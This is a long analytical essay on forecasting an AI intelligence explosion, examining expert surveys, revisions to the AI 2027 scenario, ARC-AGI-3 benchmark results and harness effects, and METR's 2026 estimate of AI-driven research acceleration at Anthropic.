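So the typical respondent took a fast takeoff seriously but didn't expect one. The answers hardly changed in seven years, while language models went from a research topic to products with many millions of users. But in the last of those years, the date by which respondents gave machine intelligence an even chance of arriving moved from 2060 to 2047. They may reasonably have thought that the new systems showed when AI would reach human level but not what it would do next. Or perhaps people choose "about even" when they have no strong opinion. We can't tell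 from the medians which explanation is right.

The experts' forecasts probably don't rest on a detailed picture of how AI will develop, because they changed so much with the wording of the question. Respondents to the survey by Grace and colleagues gave an even chance of machines that could do every task by 2047, but put the same chance for machines that could do every occupation at 2116. For tasks, the even chance was 17 years away when respondents named a year for a given probability, and 34 years away when they named a probability for a given year. Only 15% of the researchers contacted took part, although that isn't unusual for a large survey of experts.

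### The September 2026 warning

Some of the field's most prominent researchers have gone further than the typical respondent. According to the journalist Alina Maria Stan's *The window for action may close* (2026), more than 20 of them warned in a September 2026 paper that automating AI research could set off an intelligence explosion, and urged governments to prepare. They published it through a University of Cambridge programme. The co-authors include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, all writing in a personal capacity.

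According to Stan, the paper cites Anthropic's figures for its own work, where AI's share of approved code rose from low single digits in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026. The share of research and development that AI did with only light supervision rose from 1% to 26% between March and August 2026. The paper also mentions tentative extrapolations in which AI could automate months-long research projects by mid-2028. A year earlier, METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025) said only that AI might match people on such projects in under a decade.

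These figures are good evidence that AI is taking over more of the work, which has to happen before a software explosion can begin. They are much weaker evidence about what happens after that. A laboratory could hand all of its research to AI and still find each improvement harder than the last. Pachocki and Clark may know more about this than outsiders, because their companies run the most advanced systems. But readers can't check private knowledge, and the published case doesn't include a value of r.

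### Why experience teaches AI forecasters so little

In *How We're Predicting AI – or Failing To* (2012), Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala analysed 95 predictions of when human-level AI would arrive, to find out whether expertise in AI makes people good at predicting it. More than a third of the predictions, whatever decade they were from, put it 15 to 25 years away. Experts' predictions were similar to those of non-experts, and recent predictions were also similar to older ones that had already failed.

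They explained this with James Shanteau's finding that expertise depends on good feedback, a finding Sotala used again in his later work on superintelligence. Someone who predicts human-level AI makes perhaps a handful of predictions in a career and may not live to see the outcome. Takeoff forecasts are even harder to learn from, because takeoff happens at most once and the feedback would come during the event itself.

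Forecasters can get feedback on smaller questions, and many have recently been too cautious. Researchers surveyed by Grace and colleagues in 2023 expected AI that could prove theorems publishable in top mathematics journals to be about 22 years away. NDTV's *AI Could Start Improving Itself By 2027* (2026) reports that by October 2026 Clark was citing creative-looking mathematical results from AI as a reason to expect self-improving AI soon.

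Some specialists have been wrong in both directions. In 2025 Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, moved his forecasts later because the unusually fast progress he had thought plausible that year hadn't happened, as he explained in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*. In 2026 he moved them earlier. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* says several new models in a row had been better than he expected.

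### Grading AI 2027

*AI 2027* is unusually easy to check because it made predictions month by month. In an early review, its authors found that events were moving at about 65% of the scenario's pace. By August 2026 they put the figure at 70% to 90%, depending on which measures they included and how they combined them. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* describes the early-2026 chapter, on the automation of coding, as very accurate. The mid-2026 chapter was less accurate. It predicted that China's government would bring its AI companies together and make computing power a priority, and that the leading American company would be able to keep out well-resourced criminals, but neither had clearly happened.

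A single figure for pace can hide large differences between the measures behind it. The blog Second Thoughts pointed out that AI's uplift to research was 17% of what the scenario had predicted, and that the 65% came mostly from measures such as benchmark scores and data centre construction. One of the forecasters noted in reply that the revenue of leading AI companies had since passed the prediction. On uplift, the AI Futures Project said the grade was arguably too harsh. METR's first study of the subject came out after *AI 2027* and convinced the group that it had overestimated uplift in early 2025, so the scenario started from too high a number.

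Uplift matters most for a takeoff forecast because the scenario's explosion depends on it. Data centres can be built on schedule without AI doing any research. Even if every prediction up to August 2026 came true, those predictions would cover only the years before the explosion, and the claim that research then accelerates to superintelligence within months would remain untested.

### The revision of November 2026

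The uplift grade changed abruptly in autumn 2026. In November, METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in earlier years, mostly because of AI. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI alone accounted for a speed-up of about 1.7x, which put research five months ahead of *AI 2027*.

Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their own model, Kokotajlo's, had put the probability of a 1.7x speed-up by November below 4%. All of the project's forecasters now think a Superhuman AI Researcher will probably arrive in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow down. This is roughly the point at which a company would do better with AI researchers alone than with the best human researchers and no AI. Kokotajlo had previously given it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029, and Lifland's median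 had been around 2030. The forecasters also put the chance of AI that can automate all white-collar work before 2028 at 35% to 65%. Both milestones could fall within 2027 only if the second followed the first within months, so this is a forecast of a fast takeoff as well as an early one.

They reached these dates in several ways.

| Method | Superhuman AI Researcher |
|---|---|
| The AI Futures Model, keeping only runs with the 1.7x speed-up | February 2027 |
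| A straight line through AI's recent gains in research judgement | July or September 2027 |
| Growth in research uplift per point on the capability index | July or December 2027 |
| Growth in the share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI does | Late 2027 |
| A simple model of Davidson's, if software alone can drive an explosion | Some time in 2027 |
| Exponential growth in the uplift that employees report | Mid-2028 |

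The earliest date needs the most caution because it comes from taking the existing model and discarding every run that didn't match METR's estimate. If 4% of 10,000 runs match, the forecast depends on 400 runs that the model had treated as unlikely, and those tend to have extreme inputs. Discarding the rest is right if the model is sound and the world happens to be one of its unlikely cases, but not if the model left something out.

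The surprise is evidence that the model is missing something. Suppose someone was 90% confident in the model and thought a speed-up this large had a 40% chance if the model was wrong. Under the model, the chance was 4%. After they see the speed-up, the odds that the model is right are 0.9 × 0.04 to 0.1 × 0.4, or 0.036 to 0.040, so their confidence in it falls to 47%. Lifland and colleagues looked for what had gone wrong but reached no strong conclusions. When they also required the surviving runs to match an estimated speed-up of 1.2x in May 2026, the dates moved later.

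How surprising the speed-up was also depends on its size, which METR didn't know precisely. METR would not have been surprised by any overall pace from 1.3 to 3 times the historical rate. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of 1.15x to 1.3x in 2026. If the true figure is near the bottom of METR's range, Greenblatt was about right and the AI Futures forecasters may have changed their forecasts too much.

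Mowshowitz thinks some people did. He puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at somewhat below 50%. But he also argues that forecasters should have changed their minds months earlier, because AI companies had already been describing this acceleration. The AI Futures forecasts had been getting earlier all year. Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), and in August it moved to November 2027. Repeated revisions in the same direction can be bad luck, but they can also mean that a forecaster is giving too little weight to each new piece of evidence.

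### What agreement adds

By late 2026 several well-informed people favoured 2027 as the year full recursive self-improvement would become possible. In May Clark had put the chance of AI training its own successor without human involvement at 30% by 2027 and about 60% by the end of 2028, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic co-founder maps out how recursive AI improvement could outpace the humans* (2026). In October he said full recursive self-improvement was more likely to become possible in 2027 than in 2028. The AI Futures forecasters also came to favour 2027 in November.

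Agreement is most informative when forecasters make different mistakes, because the mistakes then tend to cancel out. If they share a mistake, adding people doesn't remove it. Suppose a fraction s of the variation in each forecaster's error comes from something all n of them share. Their average is then only as accurate as that of n/(1 + (n − 1)s) independent forecasters. With an s of 0.8, six forecasters are equivalent to 1.2 independent ones. Even if s were only 0.3, the average of the 299 people who answered the 2023 question about the intelligence explosion would be as accurate as that of about three independent forecasters.

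Clark and the AI Futures Project rely on some of the same evidence. NDTV reports that Clark changed his mind partly because of TasteVal, a test by P-Zero Research of how well AI designs experiments and interprets the results. By its measure, this ability had doubled roughly every three months since December 2025. The test has eight tasks and compares AI with 24 human experts, but it doesn't measure how well AI chooses which problems to work on. P-Zero's work had already led the AI Futures Project's Lifland to raise his estimate of how quickly AI's research judgement improves. A flaw in the test could therefore have moved both forecasts toward earlier dates.

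The same problem affects agreement between methods. In August Kokotajlo found it striking that time horizons, uplift and revenue all gave nearly the same date for the Automated Coder, which made him slightly more confident. But he had chosen the inputs for all three, and the same few AI systems had driven all three trends. He and his co-authors acknowledged that they might have unconsciously picked values that fitted their existing views, though they had tried not to look at the results first. The November methods overlap even more, since several use METR's estimate or Anthropic's own figures.

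METR's report differs in that, according to Mowshowitz, its team hadn't expected a substantial acceleration, and a result that goes against the investigators' expectations is less likely to come from wishful reading of the data. But few others can examine that data. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted the most important evidence as proprietary. It also describes the people most alarmed by the report as a small world, in which two of the most prominent voices, Paul Christiano and METR's Ajeya Cotra, are married to each other. One sceptic of an intelligence explosion complained that the report "is missing too much". Cotra agreed that the debate urgently needed more and better concrete evidence.

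## Do current language models count as a system to observe?

A system is minimally adaptive if it learns from experience to do unfamiliar tasks better. Whether a language model qualifies depends on what counts as the system, which could be the model alone, the model with its notes and tools, or the whole laboratory that keeps retraining it. The best models of late 2026 probably qualify on their own, at least within a single task. But learning that is lost when the task ends can't drive a takeoff, so a forecaster mostly needs to observe the laboratory, where people still do part of the work of improving the models.

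### Where the learning happens

A language model's weights are the numbers, set during training, that determine how it responds to text. Companies normally leave them fixed once a model is in use. An image classifier with fixed weights always gives the same answer to the same photograph, but a language model's response also depends on its context, the text of the conversation so far. After thirty moves of an unfamiliar game, a model can choose a much better move than it would have chosen on the same board without that history, because its context now includes what happened after each earlier move. Researchers call this in-context learning.

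What a model learns in context disappears when the conversation ends, unless something saves it. An agent with external memory can write notes and programs to files and read them again days later. Its weights stay fixed while its files improve. This is a simple form of continual learning, in which a system keeps accumulating knowledge after its initial training. But the model still has to find and reread the right note each time.

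A laboratory can also train its next model on the output of earlier models. The improvement is then in the weights, so every copy of the new model starts with it.

| System | What improves | What persists | What does the improving |
|---|---|---|---|
| A model in one conversation | Performance on the current task | Nothing after the conversation | The model, using its context |
| An agent with memory and tools | Notes, programs and ways of working | The saved files | The model, using software that people designed |
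| A laboratory that retrains its models | The weights of the next model | The new model and all its copies | People and AI systems together |

A laboratory meets the definition too easily. A company that makes calculators also learns from experience and releases better ones, but this doesn't make calculators adaptive. For a laboratory, the useful question is how much of the improvement work AI does.

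### The frozen-weights objection

*AI won't achieve general intelligence through scaling*, a November 2025 essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that general intelligence requires learning quickly from little data, so a large set of skills acquired slowly in training doesn't qualify. It puts the chance of AGI before the end of 2032 at well under 1 in 1,000.

Its main example is AlphaStar, a DeepMind program that reached the top league of the strategy game StarCraft II. AlphaStar first imitated human games, then played against itself for the equivalent of 60,000 years. Someone who played 16 hours a day from birth to age 35 would have about 23 years of practice, so AlphaStar needed over 2,500 times as much. It also stopped learning when its training ended. Some top players suspect that its win rate levelled off because the same few opponents kept playing it and found its weaknesses.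 The essay suggests that such a program might win a best-of-five match in one sitting but lose a best-of-100 match spread over a month.

This matters outside games because many kinds of work leave few records to train on. Psychotherapy sessions, for example, are private, so almost no transcripts exist. If an AI needs thousands of times as many examples as a person, it may never get enough.

AlphaStar is weak evidence about language models, though, because they can learn from their context and have a much broader background to draw on. They train on far more text than anyone could read, but training happens once and every copy benefits. Needing that much data won't slow a trained model down on a new task if it can learn the task from a few dozen attempts, but it will if every new field requires another large training run.

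Another claim in the essay is that no language model has ever produced a correct and novel idea in any academic field. This was already doubtful when the essay appeared. AlphaEvolve had by then found a faster way to multiply matrices, though it needed an automatic test to do so.

Wang offers a more careful basis for the objection by defining intelligence as adaptation with insufficient knowledge and resources. Under this definition, trained skill alone doesn't count as intelligence. Wang measures intelligence by how fast ability grows, so a frozen model that starts every conversation at the same level would rank the same as a calculator over its lifetime, however quickly it learned within each conversation.

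However, where the learning happens shouldn't matter. Wang argues that a definition of intelligence can't depend on biological or other features specific to humans, because it would then rule out non-human intelligence in advance. Requiring a machine to change its weights would make the definition depend on such a feature, because people learn by physically changing their brains. The problem with a frozen model is that it loses what it has learned.

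A model's weights also don't have to stay frozen. In the 2024 ARC Prize, a contest of visual puzzles, entrants used test-time training, which adjusts the model's weights using the examples in each new puzzle before the model answers. The technique reached 53.5% on hidden puzzles. The following year's winners used it with a fairly small model and scored 24% on a harder set.

### Learning a game without instructions

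A good test of in-context learning needs tasks that a model hasn't practised and can solve only by learning during the test. The contest's organiser, the ARC Prize Foundation, set out to build such a test. Its co-founder François Chollet argued in 2017 that an intelligence explosion was implausible. The foundation's paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes 135 small video games, of which 110 are private.

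Each game shows a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells. The player can press a few keys, undo a move or select a cell, but nobody explains what these actions do or how to win. The games contain no words, numbers or familiar symbols, and rely only on basic ideas such as objects, shapes and gravity. Later levels combine what the player learned in earlier ones. The designers also checked that the games differed, and considered two games too similar if one program could solve both and was less than half as long as two separate programs.

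Every game counts as solvable by people because at least two of the ten members of the public who tried it completed all its levels, but many testers didn't. OpenAI later estimated that the average tester would score 48% on the public games, which are easier than the private ones.

The score measures how many actions a player needs compared with people:

1. For each completed level, divide the number of actions a typical successful tester took by the number the AI took, and square the result. If the tester took 10 actions and the AI took 20, the AI scores 25% for that level. If it took 100, it scores 1%.
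2. Give later levels more weight. In a game with five levels, the first counts for 1/15 of the score and the last for 5/15. An unfinished level scores zero.
3. Average the scores for all the games.

Thinking doesn't count as an action, so a model can reason for any length of time between moves. The score therefore reflects how much experience of the game the model needs, but not how much computing it uses.

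When the benchmark came out in March 2026, the best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50%. A model would get about the same score if it finished only the first level of every five-level game and took 3.7 times as many actions as a person. The paper concluded that machines were still far from the highly efficient adaptation that produces major new ideas.

### From 0.5% to 99.9%

Scores rose quickly after that. Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2% in July, according to ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026). In September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness, the software that shows a model the game and passes back its moves. It scored 99.9% with a harness that used OpenAI's own method of managing context.

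The March and September scores aren't perfectly comparable, because by June the foundation had reworded its instructions to invite models to carry notes forward. But the new wording probably explains little of the rise, because the best score at that point was only 1.5%, according to ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3*.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra worked out the rules of each game and wrote them down in a shorthand it invented for that game. In one game with movable parts, its notes recorded the length of each part and the order in which to extend or retract them. With OpenAI's context management, Astra used fewer actions than the typical successful human tester on 96% of levels. ARC Prize had expected people to keep their advantage in efficiency, because it thought even an AI that could solve the games would need to explore much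 more.

This is close to the earlier example of a minimally adaptive agent learning a new game. Astra also partly meets Wang's definition, because it starts without knowing the rules, but it is less impressive on resources. Its 99.9% run cost about $340 per game, while the foundation paid human testers about $13 per game attempted, plus $5 for each one completed.

ARC Prize says it isn't claiming that Astra is AGI. The games are small, their rules never change, and each has a definite goal, while much real work has none of these features.

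By November, the benchmark could hardly separate the best models. ARC Prize's *Results* gives 100% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2, 99.1% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 97.7% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. These figures probably come from runs with each company's own context management, since the one for GPT-6 matches Astra's higher score. Other new models still did very badly. Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small scored 81.7% on the foundation's earlier benchmark of static puzzles but 2.6% on the games. So not all language models have this ability.

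### The model or the software around it

Astra's two scores differ by 37 points, even though the model was the same. If the software caused the difference, perhaps the adaptivity is in the software.

OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains what the software changes. OpenAI examined the standard harness in July, when an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, was doing poorly. The harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so Sol had to work out the game again from only its past moves and some brief notes. The harness also dropped the oldest part of the history once the context passed 175,000 characters. At one character per cell, that limit holds about 42 screens, while a late level can take a person 50 actions.

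OpenAI kept the reasoning instead, and replaced the cut-off with compaction, which summarises a long conversation so the model can continue from the summary. Sol's score on the public games almost tripled, and it produced about one-sixth as much text.

| Model | Games | Standard harness | Reasoning kept, history summarised |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Public (easier) | 13.3% | 38.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Private (harder) | 62.7% | 99.9% |

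Both the model and the software matter. With similar settings, Astra far outscored Sol, even on harder games. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra scored 96.7% with OpenAI's context management even with its reasoning switched off, 34 points more than with maximum reasoning in the standard harness. That is good evidence that memory matters more than extra thinking in these games. But the article's title goes too far, because Sol scored only 38.3% with much the same software.

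Letting a model keep its own reasoning is also very different from giving it someone else's strategy. Before the launch, the foundation hired researchers to build software around a few of the public games. With one such harness, Claude Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but stayed at 0% on another. The researchers had evidently built solutions to some games into the software, and these didn't carry over. OpenAI's settings contain no information about any game. The Decoder reports that Chollet accepts general settings of this kind, as long as the companies clearly state the settings and the cost.

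It makes most sense to credit the learning to the model and its memory together. A person who forgot every thought after each move would also struggle with these games, and we wouldn't conclude that their intelligence was in their memory alone. Even with the standard harness, where Astra had to choose what to write down, it scored 62.7%, which shows enough learning for minimal adaptivity.

The boundary between a model and the software around it also changes over time. *ARC-AGI-3* recounts that people first got language models to reason step by step by building software around GPT-3. OpenAI later built this kind of reasoning into its o1 model.

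### Practice on similar games

A high score could also come from practice. A laboratory can have a model invent puzzles like those in a benchmark, solve them, check the answers automatically and train on the reasoning that worked. After millions of such puzzles, the model may hardly need to adapt to a new one. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper suggests that this happened, deliberately or not, with the foundation's two earlier benchmarks. In one test, Google's Gemini 3 correctly used the number code for colours in those puzzles without having been told it.

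The private games are meant to prevent this, since they differ from the public ones and companies can't see them. But companies had more than five months between the launch and Astra's result to make similar games, and outsiders can't inspect the training data. Scores for OpenAI, Google and Anthropic models all rose from 0.5% or less in March to over 97% by November. The models might have become much better at learning in general, or the companies might have trained them on games like these.

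A little evidence comes from elsewhere. OpenAI cites a demonstration in which GPT-5.6 Sol beat a randomised challenge in *Slay the Spire 2*, a card game released after the model's knowledge cutoff. But the game is the sequel to a popular one, and much of it would therefore have been familiar to the model.

If practice explains most of the rise, the scores overstate how well the models adapt. They would still show that a laboratory can quickly train a model to do well in a new area if it can generate tasks and check the answers automatically. AlphaGo Zero's rapid progress in Go depended on the same condition.

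### What a takeoff forecaster needs to observe

Suppose a model starts an unfamiliar game at a skill of 20 points and reaches 60 by the end. If it keeps nothing it learned from one game to the next, it will also start its hundredth unfamiliar game at 20. The standard ARC-AGI-3 test can't show improvement across games, because a model's notes last for only one game. A perfect score therefore shows that the model learns very efficiently, but not that it gets better at learning. The essay's best-of-100 match would be more informative about an agent with memory, particularly if its opponents kept changing their tactics.

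Notes can already carry over some of what a model learns. Agno, which makes software for AI agents, gave a small Gemini model notes that GPT-5.6 had written. The small model's score on public ARC-AGI-3 games rose from 37% to 96%, and the model used a third as much text. Agno was testing its own product, and notes from a player that has already solved a game may work much like a walkthrough. Still, the notes helped a different model from the one that wrote them, so this kind of learning can spread to other AI systems without retraining.

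Agents that rewrite their own code, like the Darwin Gödel Machine, can accumulate changes to their code as well as notes, but they still can't change their language model. Retraining removes that limit, so a better model can help produce a better successor. A takeoff forecast is therefore mainly about the laboratory that retrains the model. What a model can learn in one conversation still matters because AI research is full of unfamiliar problems, and a model that can learn to solve them as it works can take over more of the research.

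Anyone who thinks we must observe an adaptive system before forecasting takeoff should probably accept that the best language models now qualify, and that the lack of such a system is no longer a reason to refuse to forecast. They could also require that the system keep what it learns, but a laboratory and its models together already do this.

If people make 95% of the improvements at an AI laboratory, its progress is mostly evidence about what people can do. As AI does more of the work, the same measurements become better evidence about a process in which AI could improve AI without people.

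## Measured effects of AI on AI research

METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026 to find out whether the company's models were improving faster than before and how much of any speed-up came from AI. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that the models were improving twice as fast in October 2026 as in the period from March 2024 to October 2025, and that most of the speed-up was due to AI.

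### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR's assessment of Anthropic took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people. METR accepted no payment but did get free use of Anthropic's models. The assessors held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) notes that they worked from records and never tried the unreleased models.

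METR's main measure was AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The assessors could include unreleased models by recording when each one became available to most employees. Scores rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

The true uncertainty is wider than that interval, which Brinsa explains covers only the error in each model's score. METR also had to assume a distribution for the difficulty of benchmark tasks, and other assumptions gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. Most of these assumptions fitted the data about equally well. At 1.1, a year would bring only about 13 months of progress at the old rate, which would be hard to notice.

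When METR included models from all developers, its estimate fell from 1.9 to 1.4. Bot Mutiny reports two possible explanations. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, in which case 1.9 exaggerates the change. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do, in which case 1.4 could be misleading.

Recent unreleased models raised the estimate. Anthropic's system card for Haiku 5.5, which describes that model's abilities and risks, gave a speed-up of 1.7x. METR got a higher figure because it had data on newer models, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that three unreleased models finished training between July and October. Mowshowitz points out that someone who saw only the public models could argue that the trend was steady except for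 one jump, at Claude Mythos. Including the internal models makes that argument harder to support.

METR's overall estimate of about 2x (range 1.3x to 3x) draws on AECI and other evidence, and the team didn't fully agree on it. It covers only well-specified tasks, which a computer program or a language model can grade. In *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, Chan and Huamani report METR's warning that progress on messier tasks may not have sped up as much. Much of AI research is messy because a program can't easily check whether an experiment was worth doing.

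### How much of the speed-up comes from AI

An AI company can also progress faster by increasing its computing power more quickly. METR had figures for Anthropic's training compute in many areas and was confident that faster growth in compute hadn't caused the acceleration.

Compute could still have been growing and contributing to progress. Suppose a company quadruples its training compute every year, and each quadrupling adds 8 points to its models' scores. Compute then accounts for 8 points a year both before and after October 2025, so it can't explain why total progress rose from, say, 10 points a year to 19.

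The remaining possible causes were AI, hiring, better ideas and other changes in how the company worked. One researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that they now tried far more of them. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. METR judged that causes other than AI had probably played a large role in late 2025, but that by October 2026 AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. It called this a guess, and Brinsa reports that Anthropic's own staff had no consensus on the share.

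If progress is 1.9 times as fast as before, the gain is 0.9. If AI accounts for 80% of that gain, or 0.72, AI alone would give a speed-up of about 1.7x, the figure behind many of the forecast revisions that November. If AI accounted for only half the gain, its speed-up would be 1.45x, or 1.15x if the overall pace were 1.3x. The result depends heavily on AI's share, which is estimated from much less data than the overall pace.

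METR had no comparison group for this judgement, such as a company with the same staff, chips and ideas as Anthropic but without AI. The assessors had to ask people what had changed, look at when it changed and consider which causes were large enough to explain the change.

People were also still involved in every iteration of the loop. AI mostly helped researchers with their work, and METR found that AI couldn't yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training. Researchers described "signs of life" that suggested this could change soon.

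### What Anthropic removed

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from the published assessment. METR says the company redacted a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could tell readers when a conclusion depended on redacted evidence, but not what that evidence was. Bot Mutiny lists estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks among the things METR had seen but couldn't describe. Both would be directly relevant to whether the acceleration will continue.

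Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. In a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that publishing what was driving the speed-up would risk showing other companies how to go faster. The worry is reasonable, but as he acknowledged, Anthropic also has a commercial interest in keeping the details secret.

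Even the full evidence might not have settled the matter. METR writes that much of what it saw had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to combine the evidence.

In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI was making its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. Only the private version of the same document included its central estimate of just below 2x and its view that a figure above 2x was plausible. According to Brinsa, METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97x from one indicator in the private version. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the company's July models posed little catastrophic risk, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

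### Why self-reports are weak evidence

Anthropic's employees gave much higher figures for their own work.

| Time in 2026 | Model | Speed-up that staff reported |
|---|---|---|
| February | Claude Opus 4.6 | 2x (median) |
| April | Claude Mythos Preview | 4x (average) |
| A few months before October | Claude Mythos 5 | About 6x |
| October | Most capable internal model | About 12x |

The October figure comes from informal Slack polls in which the company's staff voted with emoji. METR treated it as very weak evidence. It had particular reason to distrust such answers because in 2025 it had tested how well programmers judge AI's effect on their own speed.

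METR ran a trial in which 16 experienced open-source developers worked on 246 real tasks from projects they knew well. For each task, METR decided at random whether the developer could use AI. The developers took 19% longer when they could use it, but they believed it had made them about 20% faster.

The slowdown is weak evidence about late 2026, because AI tools have improved enormously since it was measured and these developers knew their own code so well that they had less to gain from help. Their mistaken belief that AI had sped them up is more worrying for anyone who relies on surveys. If experienced people can be wrong about whether AI speeds them up at all, a poll can't establish whether it makes them 6 or 12 times as fast.

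METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) describes newer data on developers as part of its work to measure AI's effect on research. In this follow-up, METR measured a speed-up of 1.04x to 1.2x, but thought this was too low because the people who expected the most from AI tended not to take part.

Randomised trials can underestimate how much AI speeds up work if developers keep out the tasks it helps with most. Suppose a developer has two tasks that would each take an hour without AI, and AI makes one of them three times as fast but doesn't help with the other. The two tasks take 80 minutes with AI instead of 120, a speed-up of 1.5x. If the developer keeps the task that AI speeds up out of the trial, the researchers see only the other one and find no speed-up. As AI improves, randomised trials become more important, but this problem gets worse and makes them harder to run.

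Surveys can also understate what AI does. Anthropic used a staff survey in its February 2026 risk report as part of an argument that its models couldn't automate research. METR (2026) found that the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk, because of its small sample, its framing and its coarse questions. Anthropic had also counted a missing answer as a "no". METR still agreed that the risk was very low, but for other reasons.

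Even an accurate figure for individual workers' productivity wouldn't measure the company's overall progress, because an experiment that takes an afternoon to set up may still have to wait for chips. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, a post from before METR's assessment, gives a rough conversion. It cites Ryan Greenblatt's estimate that AI had raised the productivity of research labour by about 1.6x, when staff were reporting 4x. He thought this would speed up overall progress by only about 1.2x, because research also needs computing power.

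Todd's two numbers fit a rule in which the overall pace of progress is proportional to labour productivity raised to the power of about 0.39. By that rule, a real labour gain of 4x would speed up progress by 1.7x, consistent with Anthropic's view at the time that 4x would mean less than a doubling. A real gain of 12x, the figure staff reported in October, would speed it up by 2.6x. The rule is very rough, but it shows that the polls and METR's estimate are closer than the figures of 12 and 2 suggest.

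### Time horizons

METR measures a model's time horizon, the length of task it completes half the time, by testing the model rather than asking its users, which avoids the problem of self-reports. The shortest of METR's original tasks take a person one second, and the longest are research problems that experts work on for eight hours, according to Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It*.

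The method needs tasks that the model fails. If a model succeeds on most of the longest ones, its horizon could be just beyond them or far beyond. Todd estimated from Claude Mythos Preview's AECI score that its horizon would be about 40 hours, when METR's longest task was 30 hours. METR considers any reading above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. METR could add longer tasks, but it would have to pay skilled people to spend weeks on each.

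Requiring a higher success rate keeps the time-horizon measure useful for longer. According to the figures Todd uses, Claude Opus 4.6 could complete 14-hour tasks 50% of the time, but it reached an 80% success rate only on one-hour tasks. This gap is also a reason not to treat a 14-hour horizon as the ability to replace 14 hours of a researcher's work, because the researcher would still have to find out which half of the answers are wrong.

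Time horizons can also grow faster without AI doing any research. *METR Time Horizons*, a post about METR's early 2026 update, put the growth at about tenfold a year, up from about threefold before 2024. It predicted that growth would slow again once reinforcement learning, which trains models by rewarding successful attempts, made up a sizeable share of compute spending. A company can get several years of unusually fast progress by moving its chips from one kind of training to another, but only until most of the chips have moved.

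### What the laboratories count

Laboratories can measure how much of their work AI does. Anthropic reported that AI produced over 80% of its approved code and did 26% of its research and development work. It said the 26% figure was based on ratings made by its own models.

The share of the work AI does is not a measure of how much it speeds up research. If AI did 26% of the work instantly and people did the rest at their old pace, the whole would take 74% as long, a speed-up of 1.35x. The real effect could be larger, because AI also helps with the rest, or smaller, if people have to spend time checking and correcting the 26%.

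Anthropic also reported that its engineers produced eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* warns that this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. A post on METR's website nevertheless used the figure to argue that the company's researchers were plausibly more than twice as productive.

In the simplest version of the argument, researchers used to spend half their time coding, and AI helps only with coding. A standard economic formula then gives the gain in their total output as the square root of the gain in code, so 8 times as much code means about 2.8 times as much output. If half the new code is padding, the useful gain in code is fourfold and output only doubles. That much padding is quite possible, since developers in METR's 2025 trial wrote between 1.2 and 2.6 times as much code per task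 when they could use AI. People may also write programs they wouldn't have bothered with before, some of them barely useful.

OpenAI aims to have an AI researcher by March 2028 and says it is making strong progress, but this target doesn't measure how much AI has sped up its research. No outside group has published an assessment of OpenAI's research speed like METR's at Anthropic, so the 2x figure applies only to Anthropic.

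### The sceptical readings

Before METR's assessment, the public evidence fitted several explanations that didn't involve AI improving AI. Todd listed them for Claude Mythos Preview, whose AECI score represented about six months of progress in two months. The jump could have been a fluke, since it came from a single model. Anthropic had been behind on the index and could have been catching up. It could also have increased training compute unusually sharply, which fitted with the model's price being about five times as high. Or AI could have learned general skills that helped with many tasks at once.

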